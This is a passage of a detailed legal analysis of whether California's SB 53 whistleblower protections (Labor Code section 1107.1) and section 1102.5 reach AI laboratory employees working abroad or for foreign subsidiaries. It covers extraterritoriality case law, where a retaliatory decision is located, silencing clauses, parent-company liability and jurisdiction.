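Both federal courts also quoted a passage from the California Court of Appeal's *McPherson v. EF Intercultural Found., Inc* (2020) that rejects the idea that California's labour laws cover a non-resident's work elsewhere, even if the work is "focused on activities and people actually in California". That description fits the local hire fairly well if she spends her days in London testing a San Francisco laboratory's model and reporting the results to its safety team.

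The holding of *McPherson* is narrower than the quotation. The case concerned section 227.3 of the Labor Code, which governs payment for unused holiday when a job ends. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) quotes the court as refusing to apply that section to a non-resident employee of a non-Californian employer who occasionally worked in California but received no wages and paid no income tax there. The secondee's employer is Californian and pays him from California, so at least two parts of that description don't fit him.

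*McPherson* cannot have limited *Ward*, although Seyfarth says it did, because the Court of Appeal decided *McPherson* on 1 April 2020, almost three months before *Ward*. The earlier decision that *McPherson* confined to overtime must have been *Sullivan*. The order matters because the court in *Ward* then gave no weight to where an employee lives, is paid or is taxed. If a court applied that approach to whistleblowers, the secondee could no longer rely much on his Californian payroll, nor a laboratory on the local hire's British address.

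### How much weight *Daramola* deserves

When a federal court decides a question of state law, it predicts how the state's highest court would rule. California's courts may find the prediction persuasive but do not have to follow it. Federal trial judges in California, however, ordinarily follow a published Ninth Circuit decision on state law until the state's courts give them a reason not to.

An employee therefore has a reason to prefer a state court. Daramola combined his California claims with federal ones and filed them in federal court. A laboratory employee who sued a Californian company in a superior court under state law alone could usually keep the case there, because a company sued in its home state generally cannot move the case to federal court on the ground that the employee is a citizen of another state or country. The state judge could consider *Daramola* but would have to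 follow *Sullivan* and *Ward*.

In *Daramola*, the Ninth Circuit could have asked the California Supreme Court for an authoritative answer, as it had in *Sullivan* and *Ward*, but it decided the state claims itself. That is understandable on these facts. Daramola's projects were in Texas, Utah and Washington, and the supervisor he accused apparently also worked outside California. He had considerable ties to the United States, but his only ties to California were the servers and the parent company. He would probably have lost under any plausible reading of section 1102.5.

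For the same reason, the decision is a poor guide to a case with stronger ties to California. The local hire's team leader may work in San Francisco, along with the executives who receive her test results and the people who trained the model. The courts in *Daramola* did not weigh ties like those. A judge who seriously considered the state-law question would have to ask whether they are enough for section 1107.1 in particular to apply, which the Ninth Circuit did not need to decide.

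The federal test also gives less weight to a statute's purpose than California's does. Edwards could put aside the investor-protection purpose of Sarbanes-Oxley because he was looking for the focus of a single provision. A California judge has to consider purpose when deciding whether the presumption holds. SB 53's purpose may still be too general to decide the question, but *Daramola* is not authority for ignoring it.

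Daramola also made no direct argument on appeal about the focus of either federal provision, and his lawsuit had failed at the pleading stage after two amendments. A better-prepared plaintiff might have gotten a fuller opinion, though probably with the same result.

*Saberin v. Alation*, the state appellate decision of July 2026 on arrest records, suggests how a California court might approach a claim by a whistleblower outside the state. In the introduction to the opinion, circulated by the California Lawyers Association (2026), the court gives two reasons for ruling against the worker in Utah: he and his arrest had no connection to California, and there was too little evidence that the company had decided there to dismiss him. Fliegel and Simons point out in *California Court Answers the Question* that the court did not treat his home in Utah as enough to decide the case. In *Daramola*,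 by contrast, the Ninth Circuit relied mainly on where the employee lived and whom he worked for. If California courts apply the *Saberin* approach to whistleblowers, their test will differ from the Ninth Circuit's.

### When employee and parent are "intertwined"

Edwards added in *Garvey* that an overseas employee's relationship with the American parent might sometimes be "so intertwined" that applying the federal provision would count as domestic. The Ninth Circuit expressly adopted this qualification, but neither court gave an example or described such a relationship. The Ninth Circuit stressed that the inquiry depends on context and that it was ruling only on the facts before it.

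The claims that have failed give some idea of how close the relationship would have to be. Daramola had American supervisors and submitted his hours to an American company. Carnero had frequent meetings in Massachusetts and alleged that he was continuously controlled from there. Garvey took his complaints to New York and alleged that managers in the United States had directed the campaign against him. Those ties were not enough, so working daily with colleagues at the parent company is unlikely to be enough either.

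The local hire would need to show more, perhaps that the parent recruited her, sets her pay and chooses her projects, while the subsidiary does little beyond processing her salary. Her argument would then begin to overlap with a claim that the parent is really her employer, which depends on corporate law as well as geography. She would also have to persuade a court that the exception applies to California statutes. It presumably does in federal court, because the Ninth Circuit used "this same reasoning" for the state claims, but no California decision requires a superior court to apply it.

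### The local hire and the secondee

On the facts given, the local hire would probably lose under *Daramola*. She has the same kind of employer and contract as Daramola did, and she also works from a foreign city on a product that belongs to the American side of the group. Her one advantage over him is that she reported a violation of a California statute, a failure to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about an incident, to California's Attorney General. But Garvey reported breaches of American law to superiors in America, and that did not help him. Under these decisions, neither the subject of a report nor the person who receives it determines where the employment is located.

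The secondee shares only one of the features that the Ninth Circuit called fundamental, his residence abroad. His employer is Californian. If he kept his Californian contract when he moved, as people on temporary postings often do, foreign law would not govern his employment either. Edwards noted that nothing in the record showed Garvey had ever worked for a Morgan Stanley operation in the United States, whereas the secondee worked for his employer there for years.

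The company's best answer comes from the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in Sarbanes-Oxley cases. In *Hu v. PTC* (2019), the board held that the key factor is the location of the employee's "permanent or principal worksite", and Donato found its reasoning persuasive. The secondee's principal worksite during the posting is London. He could argue that his permanent one is still San Francisco, since the company sent him away for a fixed period and expects him back. It is unclear from the board's phrase which worksite should count when the two differ.

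The company might also quote Edwards's remark that American employment law does not automatically protect people who "have opted to work outside the United States". That description fits the secondee poorly if the company asked him to go, and somewhat better if he applied for the posting. In any case, the appellate judges in *Garvey* and *Daramola* did not adopt the board's test as it stood. They considered the terms of the employment contract as well as the place of work, which gives the secondee a better chance than the worksite test alone.

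None of the plaintiffs in these cases was a California employee posted overseas by a California company. *Daramola* therefore does not settle whether such an employee is protected, and a court would have to decide that from *Sullivan* and *Ward*.

### Section 1102.5 on the road, and section 1107.1 so far

A section 1102.5 claim has also failed within the United States because the work was outside California. In *Hill*, a company dismissed a truck driver in South Carolina. She had a base in California, but the federal judge gave more weight to where the company had made the decision to dismiss her. Together with *Daramola*, this ruling is discouraging for staff abroad, though the two courts reasoned differently. In *Daramola*, the Ninth Circuit considered where the whole employment relationship was located, and Hill might have passed that test because her assignments were to begin and end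 in California. Both rulings came from federal courts, so neither binds a superior court in San Francisco.

None of these decisions interprets section 1107.1, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The most recent, *Saberin*, concerned a 2023 dismissal and different laws. Mayer Brown's survey of the case law, published in September 2026, lists no decision on the section's reach.

An appellate ruling on the reach of section 1107.1 is likely to take years. Daramola filed his case in 2019, and the Ninth Circuit decided it in 2024. Saberin's case moved faster, but took almost three years from his dismissal to the appellate ruling. He first sued in superior court, but the case went to private arbitration, and the public learned the arbitrator's reasoning only because he returned to court to challenge the award. A laboratory whose contracts require arbitration could win or lose an early case under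 section 1107.1 without setting a precedent.

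## Does it help the employee that the decision was made in California?

An employee abroad can try to avoid the presumption against extraterritoriality by arguing that the company broke the law inside California. For example, a manager in San Francisco might order the dismissal of a researcher in London, or the company's lawyers there might draft a confidentiality clause for staff worldwide. The researcher could then argue that the unlawful act took place in San Francisco and that she only felt its effects in London. Daramola had little evidence for this argument, and the Ninth Circuit found too little relevant conduct in California. An employee of a laboratory with its executives and lawyers in San Francisco could have much more evidence.

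The argument is stronger against a silencing clause than against a dismissal, because section 1107.1 describes the two violations differently.

### Share prices and overtime

The employee would start with *Diamond Multimedia v. Superior Court* (1999). Investors sued Diamond Multimedia in Santa Clara County for unlawfully manipulating its share price. The company objected that California's securities law did not protect people who had bought their shares in other states. The court rejected this objection in an opinion by Baxter, holding that investors could sue over losses from illegal manipulation even if, as FindLaw puts it, the share transactions "occurred outside of California". The court looked at where the "conduct which gives rise to liability" took place, and that conduct was the manipulation. The place of purchase affected only where the victims were.

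If retaliation is treated like the securities manipulation in *Diamond*, a dismissal ordered in San Francisco is a wrong committed in California, even if the employee works in London. But the statute in *Diamond* forbids manipulation "in this state", so the Legislature had already specified which act had to happen in California. Section 1107.1 has no such phrase, so an employee must first persuade the court that the decision to dismiss is the act that makes the company liable.

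The instructors in *Sullivan* relied on Oracle's decision, made at its Redwood Shores headquarters, to treat them as exempt from overtime. The California Supreme Court rejected this argument because adopting a mistaken classification policy is "not unlawful in the abstract". An employer with such a policy doesn't break the law until it fails to pay someone the overtime they are owed.

The instructors had relied on two earlier cases, against Apple and the telephone company GTE, in which customers from other states sued for fraud under California law. The court distinguished those cases in a footnote because the companies had made the fraudulent statements in California. So under *Sullivan*, a decision at headquarters counts if the law forbids the decision itself, but not if it only leads to a violation somewhere else.

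Employers have relied on *Sullivan* successfully in pay cases. Fisher Phillips' *Federal Court Limits California's Wage Hour Laws* describes a suit against a company by drivers who worked only in other states and said it had misclassified them as independent contractors. The company had its principal place of business in California and had decided there to classify the drivers as contractors and charge them an "administrative fee". The federal court held that these facts were not enough to make California's wage laws apply.

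Kruger went further in *Ward*. Charles Ward argued that United had broken the law in California by issuing defective pay statements. Kruger found nothing in the record to show that United, which has its headquarters elsewhere, prepared the statements in California. She also called a test based on the location of the conduct "hopelessly indeterminate" for pay rules. A company might prepare a statement in one state and decide its contents in another, and the employee might receive it in a third. For unpaid wages, a court could choose among the place of the decision, the place of payment and the location of the employee's bank account.

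A laboratory would quote that phrase, but Kruger was writing about section 226 "and similar wage and hour protections". Her objection is weaker for retaliation claims. An employer owes overtime whatever its reasons for not paying, so a court hearing a pay claim does not need to find out who made the decision. A retaliation claim depends on the employer's reasons, so the court has to identify the person who had them. Asking where that person was adds little to the inquiry, unless managers in different countries shared the decision.

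### A rule that silences staff

Section 1107.1(a) makes it unlawful for a frontier developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" any rule or agreement that would stop covered staff from reporting to one of the listed recipients. This wording largely overcomes the objection based on *Sullivan*, because Oracle could lawfully adopt its classification policy, whereas section 1107.1 forbids adopting a policy that silences staff. If a company's lawyers in San Francisco write a policy that no employee may contact a public authority without their approval, and its executives adopt it there, the company has broken the law before anyone in London tries to report anything.

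The drafters probably did not choose these verbs with foreign offices in mind. "Make, adopt, or enforce" already appeared in section 1102.5(a), which forbids policies that stop employees from reporting violations of the law. SB 53 added "enter into" and extended the ban to contracts. Still, a court has to apply the statute's words, which forbid making such a policy or contract as well as enforcing it.

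The company's best reply is that SB 53 prohibits only rules that prevent "a covered employee" from disclosing, and that staff in London are not covered employees. This reply doesn't work for a worldwide policy, because that policy also stops covered safety researchers in San Francisco from disclosing. It works better if the company writes two policies, a lawful one for California and a restrictive one for everywhere else. A lawyer for the London staff could answer that the definition of a covered employee contains no geographic limit. The lawyer could add that a court would imply one only to keep the section from governing events outside California, whereas the company wrote the restrictive policy in San Francisco.

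That answer follows *Diamond*, but it would give rights to the foreign staff of every laboratory that writes its contracts in California, and there is no sign in SB 53's committee papers that anyone intended this. A court might accept it for the secondee, who signed his contract in San Francisco, but hesitate to accept it for the local hire.

For an individual employee, the result could depend on which verb describes what the company did:

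| What the company does | Where it happens for the secondee | Where it happens for the local hire |
|---|---|---|
| Makes or adopts a worldwide policy | San Francisco | San Francisco |
| Enters into the employment contract | San Francisco, before his posting | London |
| Enforces the contract by withholding shares | San Francisco | San Francisco, if the parent issued the shares |
| Enforces the contract by suing | Wherever it sues | Wherever it sues |

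If the secondee signed his contract before section 1107.1 took effect, he would probably have to rely on a later attempt to enforce the contract. Section 1107.1(b), which protects disclosures under section 1102.5, is narrower. It provides only that a frontier developer shall not "enter into" a contract that prevents those disclosures, so drafting a template in San Francisco would not violate it.

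### Where does a retaliatory dismissal happen?

It is harder to tell where a violation of the ban on retaliation takes place, partly because the ban is poorly drafted. In the text on Counsel Stack, the subject of "retaliates", like that of "prevents", is the rule or contract. Read strictly, the section forbids a rule that retaliates but not an individual act of retaliation. Courts are unlikely to accept that reading, because the section's provision on injunctions implies that an employee can bring a retaliation claim over discipline or dismissal. But unlike the ban on silencing rules, the ban on retaliation doesn't list the acts it covers, so the text doesn't help decide which act's location matters.

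Suppose a vice-president in San Francisco decides on Monday to dismiss the secondee because he wrote to the Attorney General. The personnel department in Dublin prepares the dismissal letter on Tuesday, and his manager in London hands it to him on Wednesday.

The company would argue from *Sullivan* that Monday's decision was not unlawful by itself. If the vice-president had changed her mind on Tuesday, the secondee would have lost nothing and had no claim. On this view, the company retaliated in London on Wednesday.

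The secondee would reply that a company can usually dismiss an employee lawfully, and that this dismissal was unlawful because of its reason, which came from San Francisco. The London manager may not have known about the report. Section 1107.1(g) supports the secondee's argument because it requires him to prove that his report was a "contributing factor" in the company's action, and the evidence for that would concern what the vice-president knew and thought on Monday.

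Neither argument is clearly right. The company describes the dismissal in the ordinary way, but the secondee focuses on what the parties would mostly dispute at trial. *Saberin v. Alation*, the arrest-record decision of July 2026, makes his argument the stronger one. According to Fliegel and Simons, the Court of Appeal concluded that the Legislature meant the arrest-record law to cover both employees in California and employers' conduct there, provided the unlawful conduct has a "sufficient connection" to the state. An employee who works elsewhere can therefore have a claim under that law if the company acted in California.

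Saberin lost on the facts. His supervisor was in Washington state, and the colleague who found the arrest record was in Utah, where Saberin worked. The two executives who decided to dismiss him were both in Illinois at the time, although one normally worked from home in California. The only other link to California was a personnel manager there who gave "input", which the arbitrator found was not substantive. The court deferred to that finding. *The Long Arm of the California Labor Code Does Not Extend* (CDF Labor Law, 2026) attributes the decision to the company's personnel staff in California, but this is probably a mistake. *Do California Employment Laws Apply to Out-of-State Workers?* (Young, 2026) describes only input, as do Fliegel and Simons, and the court could hardly have ruled as it did if the decision had come from California.

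National Law Review's *When Does California Employment Law Follow a Remote Worker Out of State?* concludes that the decision-makers' physical location at the time of the decision is critical. Employers could easily abuse such a rule in whistleblower cases. A company could fly two executives to Nevada to dismiss the secondee from there. The rule could also bring a dismissal under California law merely because a London executive was visiting San Francisco at the time. A court applying section 1107.1 could avoid both results by asking where the decision-makers ordinarily make such decisions, but *Saberin* weighs against that approach.

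The analogy with *Saberin* is also imperfect. The arrest-record laws forbid an employer to use certain records in employment decisions, so the decision is itself the forbidden act. Section 1107.1 forbids retaliation, which arguably isn't complete until the employee suffers it. The court was also interpreting only the two arrest-record laws. Superior courts must generally follow a published Court of Appeal decision on the laws it interprets, but *Saberin* would only guide them on whistleblower claims.

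*Saberin* is clearly better for employees than *Hill* in one respect. In *Hill*, a truck driver based in California lost her whistleblower claim because the decision to dismiss her was made outside California. Under *Saberin*, a decision made in California is an additional way to qualify, so someone who works in California should not need one. If state courts follow *Saberin*, the traveller keeps her protection even if a manager at the foreign training site decided to dismiss her.

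### Harassment at sea, and software designed at headquarters

California courts have debated the effect of headquarters decisions longest under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state's main law against discrimination at work. The leading case is the California Court of Appeal's *Campbell v. Arco Marine* (1996). Michelle Campbell lived in Washington state and worked for Arco Marine, an oil shipping company headquartered in Long Beach. She did most of her work outside California, and the sexual harassment she alleged also happened outside the state. The court held that the act does not protect non-residents when the wrongful conduct takes place outside California.

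*Campbell* is narrower than employers suggest when they cite it against anyone who works outside California. Its holding requires both a non-resident employee and wrongful conduct outside the state. Harassment happens where the harasser is, and Campbell's harassers were not at the Long Beach headquarters. The court did not have to decide what would happen if a manager there had dismissed her for complaining.

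The Ninth Circuit's *Russo v. APL Marine Servs* applied *Campbell* more broadly. It upheld the dismissal of a claim against a shipping company because it found no clear evidence in the act that the Legislature meant it to apply outside California. The discussion is a few sentences long, in a memorandum that sets no precedent. Other federal courts have also disposed of California claims quickly by citing the presumption.

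A state court has since rejected the broad reading, under which the act never protects someone who works outside California. A former SpaceX employee who lived and worked in Washington state complained to California's Civil Rights Department of sex discrimination and retaliation, and said she had reported to managers in California. The department demanded documents showing where the company had made, approved or ratified the decisions about her. SpaceX refused, relying on the broad reading. National Law Review's *Civil Rights Dept. May Investigate Claims Of Out-Of-State Employee* reports that the Court of Appeal enforced the demand in 2026.

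The court did not decide that the act protected her. It stressed that an agency may investigate based on fewer Californian connections than an employee needs to win. Even so, the ruling helps, because the evidence of who decided a dismissal, and where, is usually in the company's files. Section 1107.1(h) mentions administrative proceedings as well as lawsuits. An employee abroad could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who investigates retaliation, and argue that the commissioner may ask the same questions. The demand in SpaceX's case also covered approval and ratification, so a company might not escape by having its London office propose a dismissal that its San Francisco office must approve.

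The closest ruling to the silencing clause is in *Mobley v. Workday*, where job applicants allege that Workday's screening algorithms discriminate by race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin dismissed an earlier version of their California claims because they had not alleged a connection to the state. They then alleged that Workday designed, developed, maintained and controlled the software from its California headquarters. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she let the claims go ahead on 22 June 2026.

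A contract template that lawyers write in San Francisco for use in twenty countries resembles that software, because in both cases people at headquarters make one thing that harms people wherever the company uses it. But Lin had to assume that the applicants' allegations were true, and Workday can still contest them. Her ruling shows that the argument can survive a motion to dismiss, which Daramola's did not.

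The outcome can also depend on what the employee writes in the complaint. In *Paparella*, the Arizona resident's suit, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the wrongful-dismissal claim but allowed him to amend it to explain the connection to California more clearly. An employee abroad should therefore name the person who ordered the dismissal and say where that person was. The address of the headquarters is not enough, and National Law Review's *California Law Does Not Apply To Remote Worker* reports that it was not enough for Saberin.

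### Dismissing the secondee and the local hire

If a vice-president decided in San Francisco to dismiss the secondee, the location of that decision is his best argument, and a superior court that followed *Saberin* could well let his claim proceed. Because the Californian company employed him directly, he doesn't have to connect the vice-president to a separate employer. He can also answer the constitutional objection, because section 1107.1 would be regulating what a Californian company's managers do in California, whereas the Illinois law in *Edgar v. MITE* governed transactions wholly outside the state. He would still have to win the comparison between Californian and British law.

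His claim becomes much weaker if the head of the London office made the decision and the San Francisco office was only told about it. The evidence will often fall between these two cases. A message from San Francisco saying "we can't keep him" would probably count as an order, while a note confirming his notice period would be the kind of input that didn't help Saberin. A company that knows the case will want its London managers to make such decisions themselves and record that they did. This would weaken the secondee's claim under California law even if the San Francisco office had quietly made its wishes clear.

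The local hire can make the same argument, but hers is weaker. Her formal employer is the British subsidiary, and its managers signed the letter. She would have to show that somebody in San Francisco gave them an instruction they were not free to refuse. Even that might not be enough under the federal whistleblower laws. Garvey made a similar allegation and lost, because the federal test depends mainly on where the employment relationship is located and gives little weight to where the decision was made. She has a better argument under *Saberin*, but that case concerned a worker whom the Californian company employed directly. A court could accept that the order came from California and still hold that the parent was not her employer.

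### Suing over the clause

An employee can challenge a silencing clause without first losing her job. The traveller is a covered employee in San Francisco, and if the worldwide policy binds her, she can sue over it there. She could seek a temporary injunction, which the court could later make permanent. The chilling effect on her colleagues would be easy to show because the policy binds them all.

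Her lawsuit could do more for staff abroad than their own lawsuits could. If a court ordered the company to withdraw the whole policy, the secondee and the local hire would be freed from it too, and the court would not need to decide whether either is a covered employee. The company would ask for a narrower order that released only its staff in California, and many judges would grant that. The company would then have to publicly defend a policy that forbids its researchers in London to tell the authorities things that its researchers in San Francisco may tell them.

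The secondee could sue in his own name if he is still a covered employee during his posting. His argument that he is covered is stronger here than in a claim over his dismissal, because the drafting was done in San Francisco. The local hire would also have to show that he is a covered employee, but without a Californian contract or any past work in the state to support his argument.

Money is a smaller part of these claims. Section 1107.1 sets no sum for someone who was only told to keep quiet, and that person may have no loss to prove. California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue on the state's behalf for breaches of the Labor Code, supplies a default penalty where a section has none, but the employee must have suffered the breach personally. Damages matter more if the company enforces the clause by cancelling shares, the risk that Kokotajlo faced. If the San Francisco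 parent cancelled a London employee's shares, the employee could claim their value as damages for an act of enforcement in California.

If the company instead sued the local hire in London for breach of a contract governed by English law, the enforcement would take place there. A California superior court could order the parent company to stop the enforcement, because it has jurisdiction over the parent, but the English judge would not be applying section 1107.1.

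## Is an employee of a foreign subsidiary employed by a "frontier developer"?

Section 1107.1 binds only frontier developers, and the local hire works for a British company that may never have trained a model. Even if the section applied in every country, she would have to connect her dismissal to the company that did the training. This problem comes from company structure, so it can also arise inside California. A San Francisco laboratory might train its models through one company and employ its safety researchers through another. A researcher dismissed by the second company would have to make the same connection, even though she worked in California.

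The traveller, the secondee and the divided worker avoid this problem if the California company that employs them also trained the model. The secondee should check that his posting did not move his contract to the British subsidiary.

### How SB 53 treats a group of companies

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer refers to "a person", and each company in a group is ordinarily a separate legal person. The bill also treats affiliates as separate persons, defining an affiliate as a person that controls, or shares a controlling owner with, another person.

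The transparency act uses affiliates only to count revenue. If a laboratory takes in $300 million a year and its parent $400 million, their combined revenue exceeds $500 million, so the laboratory is a large frontier developer. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that the count may include major investors. Investors would count only if they controlled the developer, and the act does not define control.

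The whistleblower chapter uses the transparency act's definitions of foundation model, frontier developer and large frontier developer but, according to the text on AGORA, not its definition of "affiliate". Affiliates' revenue can still make a company a large frontier developer, which must then run the anonymous internal channel. The ban on retaliation applies to frontier developers of any size and doesn't mention affiliates.

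Legislatures can expressly bind a whole corporate group. In 2010, Congress extended the whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to subsidiaries and affiliates whose finances appear in a public company's consolidated accounts. Section 2810.3 of California's Labor Code makes some businesses share liability with the labour contractors that supply their workers, but only for wages and workers' compensation. SB 53's drafters defined "affiliate" but did not use the term to extend the bill's ban on retaliation.

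The omission may have been unintentional. The committee papers do not discuss subsidiaries, and the drafters probably thought of a laboratory as one company. On a strict reading, a laboratory could escape section 1107.1 by moving its safety team into a separate company, and a judge told to construe the act liberally would not want to allow that. But reading "or its affiliates" into the section would add a rule that the Legislature did not write. A court is more likely to ask whether the parent itself retaliated, or whether the parent was also the employee's employer.

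### Retaliation by the parent itself

Section 1107.1(a) forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against "a covered employee". The chapter defines a covered employee by her responsibilities and doesn't specify who must employ her. If a vice-president of the Californian parent ordered the British subsidiary to dismiss the local hire, the dismissed employee could argue that a frontier developer had retaliated against a covered employee, whoever paid her salary.

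The US Supreme Court accepted a similar reading of Sarbanes-Oxley in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). The plaintiffs worked for private firms that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were subject to the act but had no employees. The act barred public companies and their contractors from retaliating against "an employee", and the Court held that this included the contractors' own employees.

But without a limit, the phrase would cover too many people. Section 1107.1(d) requires a frontier developer to notify "all covered employees" of their rights, and OpenAI can hardly have a duty to notify a rival's safety researchers. The rules on injunctions also assume that the frontier developer is the one that disciplines or dismisses the covered employee. A court would therefore have to infer some link between the developer and the employee. It could require direct employment, or ask whether the developer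 had power over the employee's job. No court has decided which test applies, but the second fits the purpose of the section better, because a company that can end a researcher's job can silence her even if another company pays her.

The local hire has a simpler argument if the Californian parent granted her shares. The parent is then a party to the share agreement, and any clause in it that stopped her from reporting would be part of a contract that a frontier developer had entered into, so she would not have to prove that the parent employed her.

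Section 1102.5 applies to more companies than SB 53 does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises it as binding employers and any person acting on an employer's behalf. A parent that makes dismissal decisions for its subsidiary could fit that description. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), the California Supreme Court interpreted comparable words in the Fair Employment and Housing Act to let job applicants sue a company that did medical screening for employers, even though that company would never have employed them. Federal trial courts have mostly refused to hold individual managers liable under section 1102.5, but a company that makes another company's personnel decisions is more like the defendant in *Raines*.

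### When the parent counts as an employer

The local hire could also argue that the parent is legally her employer. Three doctrines allow this, each with its own test, and all predate SB 53.

Joint employment means that two companies employ the same worker at once. In the leading case, *Martinez v. Combs* (2010), strawberry pickers sued the merchants who bought their employer's crop after he failed to pay them. The California Supreme Court held that a company employs a worker if it controls her wages, hours or working conditions, if it allows her to work when it could stop her, or if it engages her in an ordinary employment relationship. The pickers lost because the merchants had no such power over them.

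That definition comes from the state's wage orders, so a court might not use it in a retaliation case. It could look instead to *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), in which a worker at a franchised restaurant sued the franchisor over harassment by her supervisor. The California Supreme Court asked whether Domino's had kept a general right of control over matters such as hiring, supervision, discipline and dismissal at the restaurant. The court found that it had not, although Domino's set detailed standards for how franchisees ran their businesses. A laboratory would argue that its worldwide safety rules are like those standards, and under *Patterson* rules of that kind would not make it the local hire's employer.

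Courts use the integrated enterprise test to decide whether two companies are so closely connected that they are a single employer. Federal courts developed the test, and the leading California decision is *Laird v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1998). The test has four factors: interrelated operations, common management, centralised control of labour relations, and common ownership or financial control. Common ownership is never enough by itself. The most important question is usually which company made the final decisions about the plaintiff's employment.

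The test helped a whistleblower in the California Court of Appeal's *Mathews v. Happy Valley Conference Center, Inc* (2019). Jeremiah Mathews worked at a conference centre with three full-time employees, a separate corporation that belonged to a church with about 250,000 members. He reported that the centre's director had sent sexual messages to a younger colleague, and a board member of the centre dismissed him within a month. But the church's general counsel had received his report and arranged the investigation. The jury found that the church and the centre were a single employer and held both liable for all of the damages, including those under section 1102.5.

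Proskauer's *Mathews v. Happy Valley Conference Ctr* (2020) reports that the Court of Appeal upheld the single-employer finding, the whistleblower verdict and $500,000 in punitive damages, and reversed only on the claim under the Fair Employment and Housing Act. The decision shows that a parent organisation can be held liable for retaliation against someone on a subsidiary's payroll. But the court reviewed the single-employer finding under Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, which would not have covered the centre alone because it had too few employees. On section 1102.5, the defendants objected mainly that the jury had applied the wrong version of the statute. An employee who relied on *Mathews* under section 1107.1 would still have to persuade the court that the single-employer test applies to that section.

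An alter ego claim goes further, because the court disregards the subsidiary's separate legal existence. In *Sonora Diamond Corp. v. Superior Court* (2000), the Court of Appeal required that the companies share their interests and ownership so completely that they have no real separate existence, and that it be unfair to treat the conduct in question as the subsidiary's alone. Courts consider whether the companies mixed their money, kept separate records, followed corporate formalities and gave the subsidiary enough capital. A court might decide that English law governs whether it can disregard a British company, and English law is stricter. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the UK Supreme Court limited the remedy essentially to people who use a company to evade an existing legal obligation.

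The outcome for the local hire under these tests depends on how the laboratory manages her. If a team leader in San Francisco assigned her work each week and wrote her performance rating, and the parent set her salary and shares, she would have a good argument for joint employment, even if the London office handled payroll and holidays. If a vice-president in San Francisco also made the final decision to dismiss her, the integrated enterprise test would favour her too. If her London manager assigned the work, rated her and could dismiss her without approval, both arguments would probably fail, even though the parent owned the subsidiary and used all its results. An alter ego claim would fail in either case if the subsidiary had its own accounts and enough money to pay its debts.

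Her payslip won't show most of this. Corporate groups often pay a foreign subsidiary for research under a written agreement, which may record who directs the work. Messages about ratings and approvals would show what happened in practice.

*Daramola* leaves these doctrines open because the opinion on FindLaw rejects the claims on territorial grounds, without deciding whether Oracle America, whose staff supervised Daramola, was also his employer. But the Ninth Circuit counted his Canadian employer among the facts that placed his employment in Canada. If the local hire proved that the Californian parent also employed her, that part of the territorial argument would be weaker and she would have a better claim to the "intertwined" exception.

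### When the foreign company trains the model

A subsidiary can become a frontier developer itself, perhaps unintentionally, because later changes to a model count towards the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose the Californian parent uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model, and the British subsidiary then uses 2 × 10^25 to improve it with reinforcement learning. The subsidiary has passed the threshold if the combined 3.2 × 10^26 operations count for it, but has reached only a fifth of the threshold if just its own work counts.

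The definition of a frontier developer supports the narrower count, because it refers to the computing power "the person" has used or intends to use. Under the broader count, a small firm that fine-tuned a large public model could become a frontier developer. Trade associations asked the Legislature to clarify the status of companies that modify other developers' models, but the enacted definition does not mention such companies.

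It may also be hard to identify which company did the training. A subsidiary's researchers in London might start the run on computers that the parent rents in Texas, for a model that a third company in the group will own. The definition includes anyone who "initiated the training", so more than one company in the group might qualify. The subsidiary's argument that it isn't a frontier developer would be weakest if its own staff designed and launched the run.

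When a foreign company clearly trains the model itself, its staff work for a frontier developer without relying on any doctrine about parent companies, but this helps them little. If the British subsidiary trained the model and dismissed the local hire in London, her employer, her workplace and the retaliation would all be outside California. She would also have no claim against the Californian parent as a frontier developer, unless the parent had trained a qualifying model of its own.

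A safety researcher in the San Francisco office of a Chinese developer could rely on section 1107.1 without any territorial difficulty if the developer employed her directly. If a Californian subsidiary employed her and the Chinese parent trained the models, she would face the same problem as an employee of a foreign subsidiary, because her employer might not be a "frontier developer".

### Can a California court hear a claim against the subsidiary?

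A court also needs jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant. California's courts use this power to the full extent the Constitution allows. A court can hear any claim against a company that is at home in the state, which normally means that it was incorporated there or has its main office there. The Californian parent meets this test, but its British subsidiary does not, because a parent's location does not count as its subsidiary's.

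The US Supreme Court made this clear in *Goodyear Dunlop Tires v. Brown* (2011). Two boys from North Carolina died in a bus crash near Paris, and their parents blamed a tyre made in Turkey. They sued in a North Carolina court, naming the American company Goodyear and its subsidiaries in Turkey, France and Luxembourg. Goodyear, which had plants in the state, did not contest jurisdiction. The subsidiaries did, and the Court unanimously ruled that the North Carolina court had no jurisdiction over them.

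A court can also hear a claim that arises from what the defendant did in the state. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the US Supreme Court barred people from other states from joining a California lawsuit over a drug they had neither bought nor taken there. The subsidiary's agreement to do research for its parent is a contact with California, but the local hire is suing over a dismissal in London. She would probably need evidence that the subsidiary's own managers had arranged the dismissal with colleagues in San Francisco. Even that might not be enough, because only the defendant's own contacts with the state count. Section 1107.1(h) gives the court "jurisdiction" to grant a temporary injunction once the employee has served notice on the employer, but a state statute cannot override these constitutional limits.

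She would do better to sue the parent alone. The court could order the parent to pay her, and perhaps to use its control of the subsidiary to reinstate her. The parent could ask the court to pause the case so that she could sue in Britain. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), the California Supreme Court upheld such an order against Norwegian and Swedish families suing a Californian maker of heart valves. The families' choice of a California court carried less weight because they lived abroad. A court might treat a British researcher the same way, although those cases did not involve a California law written to protect the plaintiffs.

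### Agency workers and contractors

The Legislature removed contractors from SB 53 before passing it, but a company cannot make someone a contractor simply by calling her one. Section 2775 of the Labor Code treats a person who provides services for pay as an employee unless the hiring company proves three things:

- she is free from its control in doing the work;
- the work is outside the usual course of its business;
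- she customarily works in an independent trade or business of the same kind.

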